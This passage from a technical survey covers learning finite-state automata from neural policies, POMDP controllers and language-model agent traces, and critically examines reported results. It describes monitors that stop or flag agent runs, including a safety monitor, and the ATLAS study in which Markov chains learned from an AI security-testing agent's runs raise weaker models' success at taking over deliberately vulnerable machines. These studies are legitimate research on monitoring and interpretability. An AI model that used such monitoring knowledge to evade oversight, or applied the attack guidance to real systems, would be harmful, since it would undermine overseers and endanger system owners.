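Some of these leads are smaller against other baselines. On the first two tasks, a conventional imitation learner with 46 million parameters scored 73.6% and 53.1%, slightly better than π0. On the fourth, a model called MDT reached 21.9%. The real-world results are all multiples of 1/17, so each probably comes from 17 trials, which would make the differences only three to five trials per task.

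According to the abstract, ENAP leads by up to 27% when data are scarce. No difference in the tables matches this figure. It probably comes from a cube-stacking experiment in which the researchers cut the number of demonstrations to as little as a quarter and ENAP lost much less accuracy than the other policies.

The abstract's "39% fewer parameters" refers to the comparison with FLOWER. There, ENAP keeps FLOWER's image and language encoder and replaces the part that generates movements with a transducer and a correction network of about 560,000 parameters. Nearly all of the remaining 571 million parameters therefore belong to the encoder. The replacement is still notable because it is so small and loses no accuracy.

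It is less clear how much of the gain comes from the automaton, because the researchers did not test the same encoder and correction network without it. They did vary the threshold and the training of the history network. Without the term that pushes history vectors apart when the symbol changes, the automaton split into many states with ambiguous transitions.

The best evidence that the states help comes from a task in which the arm pushes a T-shaped block to either of two targets. The demonstrations came from two specialist policies, one for each target. A single network can average their movements and push the block towards neither target, but an automaton can keep the two plans on separate paths. ENAP reached a target in 94% of runs, compared with 50% for the best alternative. This version of ENAP also reused the expert's image encoder, which may explain part of the difference.

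The automata are small enough to read. With six starting positions for the Lego brick, ENAP learned three branches instead of six, because some positions look similar to the camera and need similar movements. A loop on the state for aligning the brick lets the robot try again when the brick does not fit. A GPT model named the states, such as "Hold", from representative images. The diagrams simplify the controller because they use a second clustering that removes noise. The formula for the movement places no limit on the correction, so a safety check on the automaton alone would not restrict what the arm does.

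### Controllers for partially observed problems

A guarantee about behaviour is possible if the extracted controller replaces the network completely. Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) do this for partially observable Markov decision processes (POMDPs) in *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning*. In a POMDP, the agent sees only an observation z = O(s) of the current state s, so it may need memory to act well. Their method, LEXPOP, trains a recurrent network by trial and error, extracts a finite-state controller from it, and calculates exactly how well the controller performs.

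The controller is a transducer policy with random choices. In memory state n, it chooses action a with probability δ(a | n, z) and moves to memory state n′ with probability η(n′ | n, z). Its product with the environment has the transition probabilities

P((s′, n′) | (s, n)) = η(n′ | n, z) · Σₐ δ(a | n, z) · P(s′ | s, a).

This is the product from the previous section, with the controller's memory in place of the DFA state. The product is finite, so a model checker can calculate the expected reward or the probability of success. The network's memory can take infinitely many values, and simulations can only estimate the network's performance.

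Hudák and colleagues compare two ways to extract the controller from about a million recorded steps of the network. One is Alergia, the merging method described earlier. The other trains a second network to imitate the first, but its memory must choose among a fixed number of states. Training uses a smooth approximation of this choice so that the error signal can pass through, and gradually sharpens the approximation. Afterwards the program feeds every pair of memory state and observation into the second network and records the action and memory probabilities. With this method, unlike Alergia, the user can limit the controller's size by setting the number of states.

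The table shows results averaged over ten runs, and higher is better. Values between 0 and 1 in the last three rows are probabilities of success. SAYNT, a leading solver that searches for controllers directly from the model, had 30 minutes, the same as LEXPOP.

| Problem | States | SAYNT | Network | Alergia controller | Three-state controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| maze-10 | 4,800 | 8.59 | 8.86 | 8.52 | 8.54 |
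| rocks-16 | 11,000 | −36.91 | −48.17 | −51.49 | −48.70 |
| network-3-8-20 | 17,000 | −10.45 | −7.36 | −8.07 | −7.70 |
| network-5-10-8 | 117,000 | −16.12 | −12.56 | −13.76 | −12.71 |
| intercept-16 | 130,000 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| evade-n17 | 314,000 | 0.58 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| drone-2-8-1 | 520,000 | 0.40 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.58 |

The three-state controllers lost at most about 5% of the network's value, and the Alergia controllers, with 4 to 20 states, lost up to about 10%. On the five larger problems, both kinds of controller did better than SAYNT. On rocks-16, SAYNT was clearly better than the network, so a faithful copy of the network could not have matched it.

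A controller with only three memory states can still be too large for a person to read. In evade-n17 the agent can receive 158,000 different observations, so a three-state controller may need a table of up to 474,000 entries, one for each pair of memory state and observation. A program can still verify this table.

The losses were larger when one controller had to work in many versions of an environment. For this setting, LEXPOP repeatedly finds the version in which the current controller does worst and adds it to the network's training. On a drone problem with 3,200 versions, the resulting controllers averaged a worst-case success probability of 0.59, compared with 0.01 for an earlier method, RFPG. However, RFPG was so slow on this problem that the researchers had to limit it to one memory state.

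In another problem, with 7,056 versions, the gap between the network and the controller grew as the network improved. An imitating network with continuous memory matched the original, so Hudák and colleagues attribute the gap to the controller's small number of memory states. The calculated value is still exact for the controller, but calculating it requires a complete model of the environment, which is rarely available for a robot arm.

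### Training a transducer by gradient descent

Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026), in *Differentiable Exact Learning*, use a network that already has the form of a transducer. It controls an agent on an unlimited grid of symbols. At each step, the agent reads the symbol in its cell, writes a symbol in its place and moves. The network, a differentiable finite-state transducer (DFST), has a memory vector h and three matrices for every input symbol x:

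- new memory: hₜ = A[xₜ] hₜ₋₁
- symbol to write: the highest score in B[xₜ] hₜ₋₁
- move: the highest score in C[xₜ] hₜ₋₁

A DFST can represent the robot's two-state policy. Let the memory be (1, 0) when the robot is dry and (0, 1) when it is wet. The matrix A[w] turns both vectors into (0, 1), A[d] turns both into (1, 0), and A[b] changes nothing. When the battery is low, the output matrix makes the first number the score for the charger and the second the score for the drying mat. After w and b, the scores are 0 and 1, so the robot goes to the mat. In the same way, a DFST can represent any finite-state transducer by using one number in its memory for each state.

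Training starts without any such structure. The network learns from the policy-trajectory observations, which leave out the expert's internal states. Gradient descent adjusts the network's matrices to reduce the squared error in its predictions of the next symbol and move. If the network fails to retain information needed 20 steps later, the error at that step changes the matrices that should have stored it. Gradient descent is much faster than the exhaustive search, but it is not guaranteed to find the right transducer.

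The experts carry out addition and multiplication digit by digit, as taught in school. These are the results of the best training runs:

| Task | Traces | Longest numbers in training | Parameters | Longest numbers tested, all correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary addition | 25 | 3 digits | 891 | 5,000 digits |
| Decimal addition | 250 | 3 digits | 8,227 | 5,000 digits |
| Binary multiplication | 100 | 5 digits | 5,280 | 1,000 digits |
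| Decimal multiplication | 10,000 | 5 digits | 162,108 | 1,000 digits |

The tests used random numbers and numbers that repeat one digit, and a single wrong action counted as a failure. Adding two 5,000-digit numbers made only of ones takes 50,070,010 actions. Each task had nine training schedules, of which five reached the limit of the tests in binary addition, three in binary multiplication, five in decimal addition and two in decimal multiplication.

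A DFST with 4,335 parameters also learned a universal controller, which reads the description of a Turing machine from the grid and carries out its steps. The training set had 75 traces from five machines, with inputs of at most five symbols. The trained controller handled inputs of 500 symbols on ten tasks, five of which used machines not in the training set. Its weights stayed the same across tasks, because the program to run is part of the input.

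These solutions are not the only ones that fit the training traces. Papazov and colleagues constructed a 14-state controller that matches the 11-state expert on every binary addition with up to three digits, but stops too early on longer numbers. They also trained networks of a DFST variant whose matrices contain probabilities, making them large enough to represent this wrong controller. Five of the six networks still reached 5,000 digits. Gradient descent seems more likely to find rules that keep working on longer inputs, but nobody has explained why. The probability variant also failed to fit even small sets of traces for decimal arithmetic.

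### From a trained network to a proof

Papazov and colleagues prove that no algorithm can calculate, for every pair of grid agents, a length such that if the two agents agree on all inputs up to that length, they agree on all inputs. They therefore extract a finite transducer from the trained network and prove the transducer correct.

The extraction program runs the network on random inputs and collects its memory vectors. It links any two vectors less than a distance ε apart, and each linked group becomes a state. If a state has two successors for the same symbol, the program tries to merge them. If a merge leads to a contradiction, such as two different actions for the same state and symbol, the program halves ε and starts again. It continues until the transducer is deterministic, whereas ENAP keeps both successors. In one example, the transducer stopped changing after 23 runs. For the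 probability variant, further training pushes each probability close to 0 or 1, and the program selects the most likely successor and action.

The proof matches each extracted state with a phase of the expert's algorithm, such as carrying a one. It shows that the match holds at the start, and that every step takes the same action as the expert and preserves the match. By induction, the extracted controller and the expert agree on inputs of any length. GPT-6 Astra wrote eight such proofs, which cover all five tasks. The researchers verified the arguments, and programs check the finite lists of transitions. The extracted universal controllers therefore correctly simulate every binary Turing machine on every non-empty binary input.

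The proofs apply to the extracted transducers, and they carry over to an ordinary DFST only if its memory vectors fit the extracted states on every further run. For the probability variant, the memory must also stay close enough to a single state that leakage into other states and rounding errors cannot change an action. The experiments support these assumptions but do not prove them, so a user who needs the guarantee should run the extracted transducer instead of the network.

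Unlike L*, this method has the advantage of needing no queries. The 25 traces for binary addition came from ordinary runs of the expert, so the learner never had to put it into an unusual situation. But L* with a perfect teacher always ends with the correct automaton, while a DFST may fail to train, and its success is certain only after someone has extracted a transducer and proved it correct. That proof also requires the expert's algorithm, which Papazov and colleagues had because they designed the experts. With an unknown expert, the extracted transducer would be a hypothesis that still needed testing. Their traces also had no errors and used at most 12 symbols, so the experiments avoid the problem ENAP has to solve first, turning camera images into a reliable alphabet.

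## Finite-state models of language-model agents

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model repeatedly chooses an action, such as editing a file or searching a database, and then reads the result. Its log is mostly text, so a learner has to sort the steps into a finite alphabet before it can build an automaton, just as ENAP first sorts camera images. In 2026 two research groups built automata this way, one sorting the steps with fixed rules and the other with the help of a language model. Both groups worked from recorded runs and present their automata as a way to see what agents do.

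### One state for each kind of step

Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Automata from Agent Traces*, build a single automaton from all the recorded runs in a dataset:

1. Fixed rules turn each message into a symbol, called an activity, such as the name of the tool that the agent called.
2. The program builds a prefix tree of the runs.
3. It merges all nodes that the same activity leads to.
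4. It deletes any transition that occurred only once in the dataset, unless this is the only way out of a state.

If a coding agent searches, edits, searches again and runs its program, the tree has two nodes for searching. The third step merges them, so the diagram shows a loop between searching and editing. Every state is accepting, so the machine rejects a run only when the current state has no transition for the next activity.

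Each activity gets one state and the start gets another, so a dataset with 24 activities produces 25 states. The automata are therefore small because of the choice of alphabet. The conference abstract of *Automata from Agent Traces* calls the automaton "provably minimal", but the theorem in the full paper proves only the number of states. The smallest automaton for the same language would merge the states of any two activities that allow exactly the same continuations.

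The table lists the twelve public datasets. The last column is the probability that a classifier using the automaton ranks a random failed run above a random successful one. Guessing would give 0.5.

| Dataset | Tasks | Runs | States | Failure prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-smith | programming | 500 | 10 | 0.70 |
| SWE-agent | programming | 2,000 | 25 | 0.80 |
| WebArena | websites | 8,337 | 25 | 0.90 |
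| Mind2Web | websites | 500 | 8 | no labels |
| AgentNet | desktop programs | 5,000 | 25 | 0.89 |
| OSWorld | desktop programs | 2,166 | 27 | 0.77 |
| GUI-Odyssey | phone apps | 7,735 | 7 | left out |
| tau2-bench, airline | customer service | 800 | 18 | 0.86 |
| tau2-bench, retail | customer service | 1,824 | 19 | 0.78 |
| tau2-bench, telecom | customer service | 1,824 | 43 | 0.94 |
| ATBench | safety tests | 1,000 | 15 | 0.89 |
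| Who_and_When | teams of agents | 184 | 9 | failures only |

Cho and colleagues left out GUI-Odyssey because the last activity in each of its runs gives away the outcome.

### What a state remembers

A state in these automata records only the last activity. Suppose the wet robot's log contains many copies of the runs br and wbdr, where b means that the battery is low. Because b follows w in one run and r follows b in the other, the program builds a machine that also accepts wbr, in which the robot recharges while wet. This method always merges the histories b and wb because both end in b, whereas L* would separate them because a recharge is allowed after b but not after wb.

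Cho and colleagues' measurements confirm this. On all twelve datasets, the automaton's predictions match those of a simple table of which activity follows which, to within 0.0009 bits. Two runs with the same activities in a different order reach different states only if they end with different activities, but Cho and colleagues make this claim without the condition.

Tran-Truong and Le (2026), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable*, offer a way to check whether such a short memory is enough. They fit a Markov chain to an agent's runs, which is a set of states with fixed probabilities of moving from one to another. They then compare it with a model that also remembers the previous state, using the Akaike information criterion:

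Δ = 2(k₂ − k₁) − 2(ℓ₂ − ℓ₁).

Here k is the number of free probabilities in a model, ℓ is the logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the recorded runs, and the subscript is the number of states the model keeps in memory. The model with the shorter memory is preferable if Δ is positive.

For SWE-agent, the figures that Cho and colleagues report support the longer memory. Knowing the last two activities instead of one reduces the uncertainty about the next one from 1.06 to 0.80 bits. Over the roughly 111,000 steps in the dataset, this lowers Δ by about 40,000, while the extra probabilities for 24 activities raise it by at most about 25,000. Tran-Truong and Le have so far validated their method only on simulated runs.

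### What high fitness shows

The fitness of a run is the share of its steps that the automaton can follow. Cho and colleagues set aside a fifth of each dataset, built the automaton from the rest and measured an average fitness of at least 0.997 on the held-out runs.

A one-state machine that accepts everything has a fitness of 1.000. Evidence-driven state merging produced this machine on these datasets because they contain no forbidden words. The automata of Cho and colleagues rejected every random sequence and at least 99.9% of shuffled runs, but these tests are easy to pass. The SWE-agent automaton has about 51 of 600 possible transitions, so a long random sequence almost certainly contains a missing one. Smaller changes are harder to detect. When the researchers deleted a single activity from telecom runs, the automaton still accepted 39% of them.

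High fitness therefore means that new runs from the same dataset rarely contain a new pair of consecutive activities. Fitness alone predicts failure no better than chance, so a high value is not evidence that the agent is doing well.

The three tau2-bench datasets contain runs by four language models from early 2025. One automaton built from the runs of all four had a fitness of 1.000 on each model's runs, and Cho and colleagues conclude that the tools and prompts shape an agent's behaviour more than the model does. But an automaton that includes every model's transitions should fit every model. A better test is to build the automaton from one model's runs and replay another's on it. The average fitness in this test was between 0.96 and 0.99, so the models tend to take the same kinds of step in the same order, although how often they take each step can still differ.

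### Predicting the next step and failure

Across five datasets, predicting the next activity only from how common each activity is leaves 2.44 bits of uncertainty, equivalent to choosing among 5.4 equally likely options. Knowing the automaton's state reduces this to 0.93 bits, or 1.9 options. A model given the last seven activities reaches 0.75 bits without the automaton and 0.73 with it.

Cho and colleagues also gave the language model GPT-4.1-mini information from the automaton and asked it to predict the next activity. On all eight datasets tested, its accuracy was 0.8 to 25.3 percentage points higher than with Agent Workflow Memory, which supplies typical sequences from successful runs. The difference was largest on SWE-smith, but the reported accuracy of 100% there is hard to reconcile with the 0.63 bits of uncertainty about the next activity that remain when the last one is known, or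 with the 86% accuracy of a neural network trained on the same sequences.

A classifier predicts failure from the number of visits to each state, the length of the messages there, the number of errors and how unusual the transitions were. On SWE-agent, one version scored 0.81. A classifier of the same type that used only the sequence of activities, with no automaton and no messages, scored 0.79. This small difference could come from the messages, so it does not show that the automaton itself helps. Halfway through a run, the score was 0.73.

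The paper also simulates a monitor that stops a run when it revisits old states too often. On SWE-agent, the monitor caught 95.5% of failures after an average of 32% of the run. But 85.9% of the runs it stopped were failures, only slightly more than the 84.3% failure rate across all runs in the test. Stopping every run would have given a slightly better combined score for precision and recall (0.914 instead of 0.904). With a much stricter threshold, the monitor stopped about 38 runs, all of which later failed. These were just 11% of the failures, but 38 runs picked at random would all be failures only about 0.15% of the time, so very frequent revisiting does predict failure.

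*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, describes a related monitor called ProbGuard, which learns a Markov chain from runs and warns when an unsafe state is likely. Cho and colleagues' classifier predicted failure better than ProbGuard on five datasets, averaging 0.82 against 0.64. However, ProbGuard normally relies on handwritten descriptions of dangerous situations, which Cho and colleagues had to replace with plain activity names.

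### Letting a language model choose the alphabet

In *ATLAS*, Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues (2026) study a security-testing agent that tries to gain full control of deliberately vulnerable computers. They record 20 runs of at most 20 steps on each of 12 computers. A language model then converts the runs into symbols in three stages. It proposes categories for the agent's actions and the computer's replies, merges categories with similar meanings, and assigns each step one action category and one reply category.

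Alergia, the merging method described earlier, then learns a Markov chain for each machine. Two states in a chain can have the same label if different steps tend to follow them, so a state can represent more than the last step. In one chain, after finding a weakness it could use, the agent succeeded immediately in only 30% of cases and otherwise kept exploring. Such percentages are rough because the chains have few steps per state. One chain has 57 states, and 20 runs contain at most 400 steps, or about seven per state.

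To test whether the chains contain useful knowledge, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues gave them to weaker language models, which made five attempts on each machine. They tried four forms of help:

- Common path: a program lists the most frequent steps that led to success.
- Minimal: a stronger language model turns the chain into a plan of two or three steps.
- Guided: the stronger model writes a longer guide.
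- Dynamic: a program follows the current state in the chain and suggests one action at a time.

| Help | Success, 8-billion-parameter model | Success, 14-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0% | 1.7% |
| Common path | 1.7% | 11.7% |
| Minimal | 8.3% | 11.7% |
| Guided | 8.3% | 21.7% |
| Dynamic | 28.3% | 38.3% |

Each percentage comes from 60 attempts, so the smaller model's drop from 5.0% to 1.7% is a difference of two successes, too small to mean much. Dynamic help made a much larger difference, adding 14 successes for the smaller model and 22 for the larger one. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues explain that small models lose track of where they are in a longer plan, and that the program keeps track for them.

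It is less clear how much of the gain comes from the automaton. The dynamic mode also detects repetition and dead ends, and the experiment included no comparison with step-by-step hints from a single successful run. Each chain came from runs on the same machine that the weaker model then attacked. The experiment therefore shows that a chain can pass on a known solution, but it did not test whether a chain helps with a new problem.

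### What it would take to query an agent

Both groups worked from recordings, so they learned passively. They also needed a different kind of model from the one L* learns, because L* assumes that the same history always gets the same answer, and a language model usually samples its replies at random. After identical histories, an agent may search in one run and edit in the next. Alergia represents this randomness with probabilities. The automata of Cho and colleagues are deterministic, since each activity leads from a given state to only one next state, but the program adds counts to predict which activity comes next.

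A finite model may also be inadequate for some agents. Koohestani, Li and colleagues prove in *Are Agents Probabilistic Automata?* (2025) that an agent's possible runs form a regular language if its lasting memory has a fixed size and situations with the same label always allow the same moves. This guarantee does not cover an agent that can keep adding to a file of notes.

Active learning is possible for systems that behave randomly. *Exact Distinguishability in Non-Markovian Decision Processes* (2026) discusses a variant of L* by Tappler and colleagues that learns a Markov decision process by experimenting on a live system. The variant compares output probabilities, rather than single outputs, after different histories and tests each hypothesis statistically.

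For a language-model agent, every such experiment needs a reset of both the conversation and the computer on which the agent works. The tester also has to repeat each query. To estimate the probability of an action to within ε, with a chance of at most d of a larger error, it is enough to use

N ≥ ln(2/d) / (2ε²)

repetitions. For ε = 0.1 and d = 0.05, this is 185. Suppose the tester controls four kinds of tool result and the agent has seven states. Rivest and Schapire's method needs up to 203 queries for a system of this size, excluding the search through counterexamples, which makes 37,555 runs. At ten cents and one minute per run, they would cost about $3,800 and take 26 days, before any tests of the finished model. The ATLAS recordings took 240 runs in total.

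The agent also chooses its own actions, so the tester cannot simply make it follow a given history. The tester can instead write the history into the language model's input and ask only for the next action. This takes a single call to the model, but the agent may react differently to actions it did not choose.

No work published in 2026 appears to have used L* or a similar method to learn how a language-model agent behaves while it works. Chen and colleagues query language models, but to learn a rule the model has been given, not the model's own behaviour. Some earlier projects come closer:

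- Carrasco, Mayr and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing constrained LLM through PDFA-learning*, learn probabilistic automata from GPT-2 as it generates text. They read the probability of each next symbol directly from the model, so they do not need repeated samples.
- A technique presented at the software-testing conference ICTSS (2025) uses language models to explore a deployed chatbot and build a model of what it can do.
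- *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (2025) checks agents whose action depends only on the current situation. Such agents have no memory, so L* would have no hidden states to find.

### Whether people can read the result

In *Interpreting Finite Automata for Sequential Data* (2016), Hammerschmidt, Verwer and colleagues give four reasons why people can interpret automata. An automaton can be drawn as a graph, a reader can follow its computation step by step, a program can generate examples from it or check its properties, and many engineers already know the formalism. But they argue that interpretability depends on what the reader wants to know and is not a property of the model.

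Their examples support this. Engineers inspected a learned model of the printer controller and found faults that its developers had not known about, even though the final model has 3,410 states. In a model of human drivers, researchers recognised loops as ways of following another car at short, medium and long distances. In both cases, the readers knew the subject well and had a specific question. Both examples are experts' reports on their own work, and neither compares readers with and without a diagram.

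Automata that model agents have also led to plausible findings. Cho and colleagues found that 44% of failed SWE-agent runs were long and got stuck in a cycle of editing, while the other 56% were short and finished normally with a wrong solution. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues reduced a 57-state chain to seven states by keeping only the shortest paths to success, and the smaller diagram shows which discovery mattered.

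However, a small diagram can omit important details. For another machine, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues reduced 41 states to seven by removing unlikely transitions and merging states that can reach one another. One merged state hides a step that was important for success. In the SWE-agent automaton, all edits share one state, whether they repair the program or break it.

Labels can also make a diagram seem clearer than the evidence allows. In ATLAS, the same language model produced the runs and labelled them, and the paper reports no comparison with human labels. The model is given the whole run when it assigns labels, so it may label a reply as a usable weakness because the agent later used it. This would make the path from discovery to success look more predictable than it was for the agent. Fixed rules avoid this problem, but someone has to write them for each dataset.

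An online article by Cho and colleagues, *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026), makes a stronger claim about the states of their machine: "When a run fails, that is where it broke." Their measurements for SWE-agent give little support to this claim. At each state, they compared what successful and failed runs did next, using a measure that is 0 for identical probabilities and 1 for no overlap. The largest value was 0.014. Failed runs took each next step with almost the same probability as successful runs, so the diagram does not show where most of them went wrong.

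Someone who understands an agent should be able to predict what it will do in a new situation. The automata of Cho and colleagues predicted new runs from the same dataset fairly well, but their fitness on other datasets was between 0 and 0.51. The ATLAS paper does not test predictions on new runs.

Neither group reports a test with human readers, but Cho and colleagues compared several ways of presenting an automaton to GPT-4.1-mini. On the retail dataset, the model correctly predicted 27.6% of next activities without help, 52.2% when given the current state and the full automaton, and 65.1% when given only the next-step probabilities and a list of common continuations. People may use a diagram differently, and Lopez-Miguel and colleagues plan user studies to test whether their models help people understand why an agent succeeds or fails.
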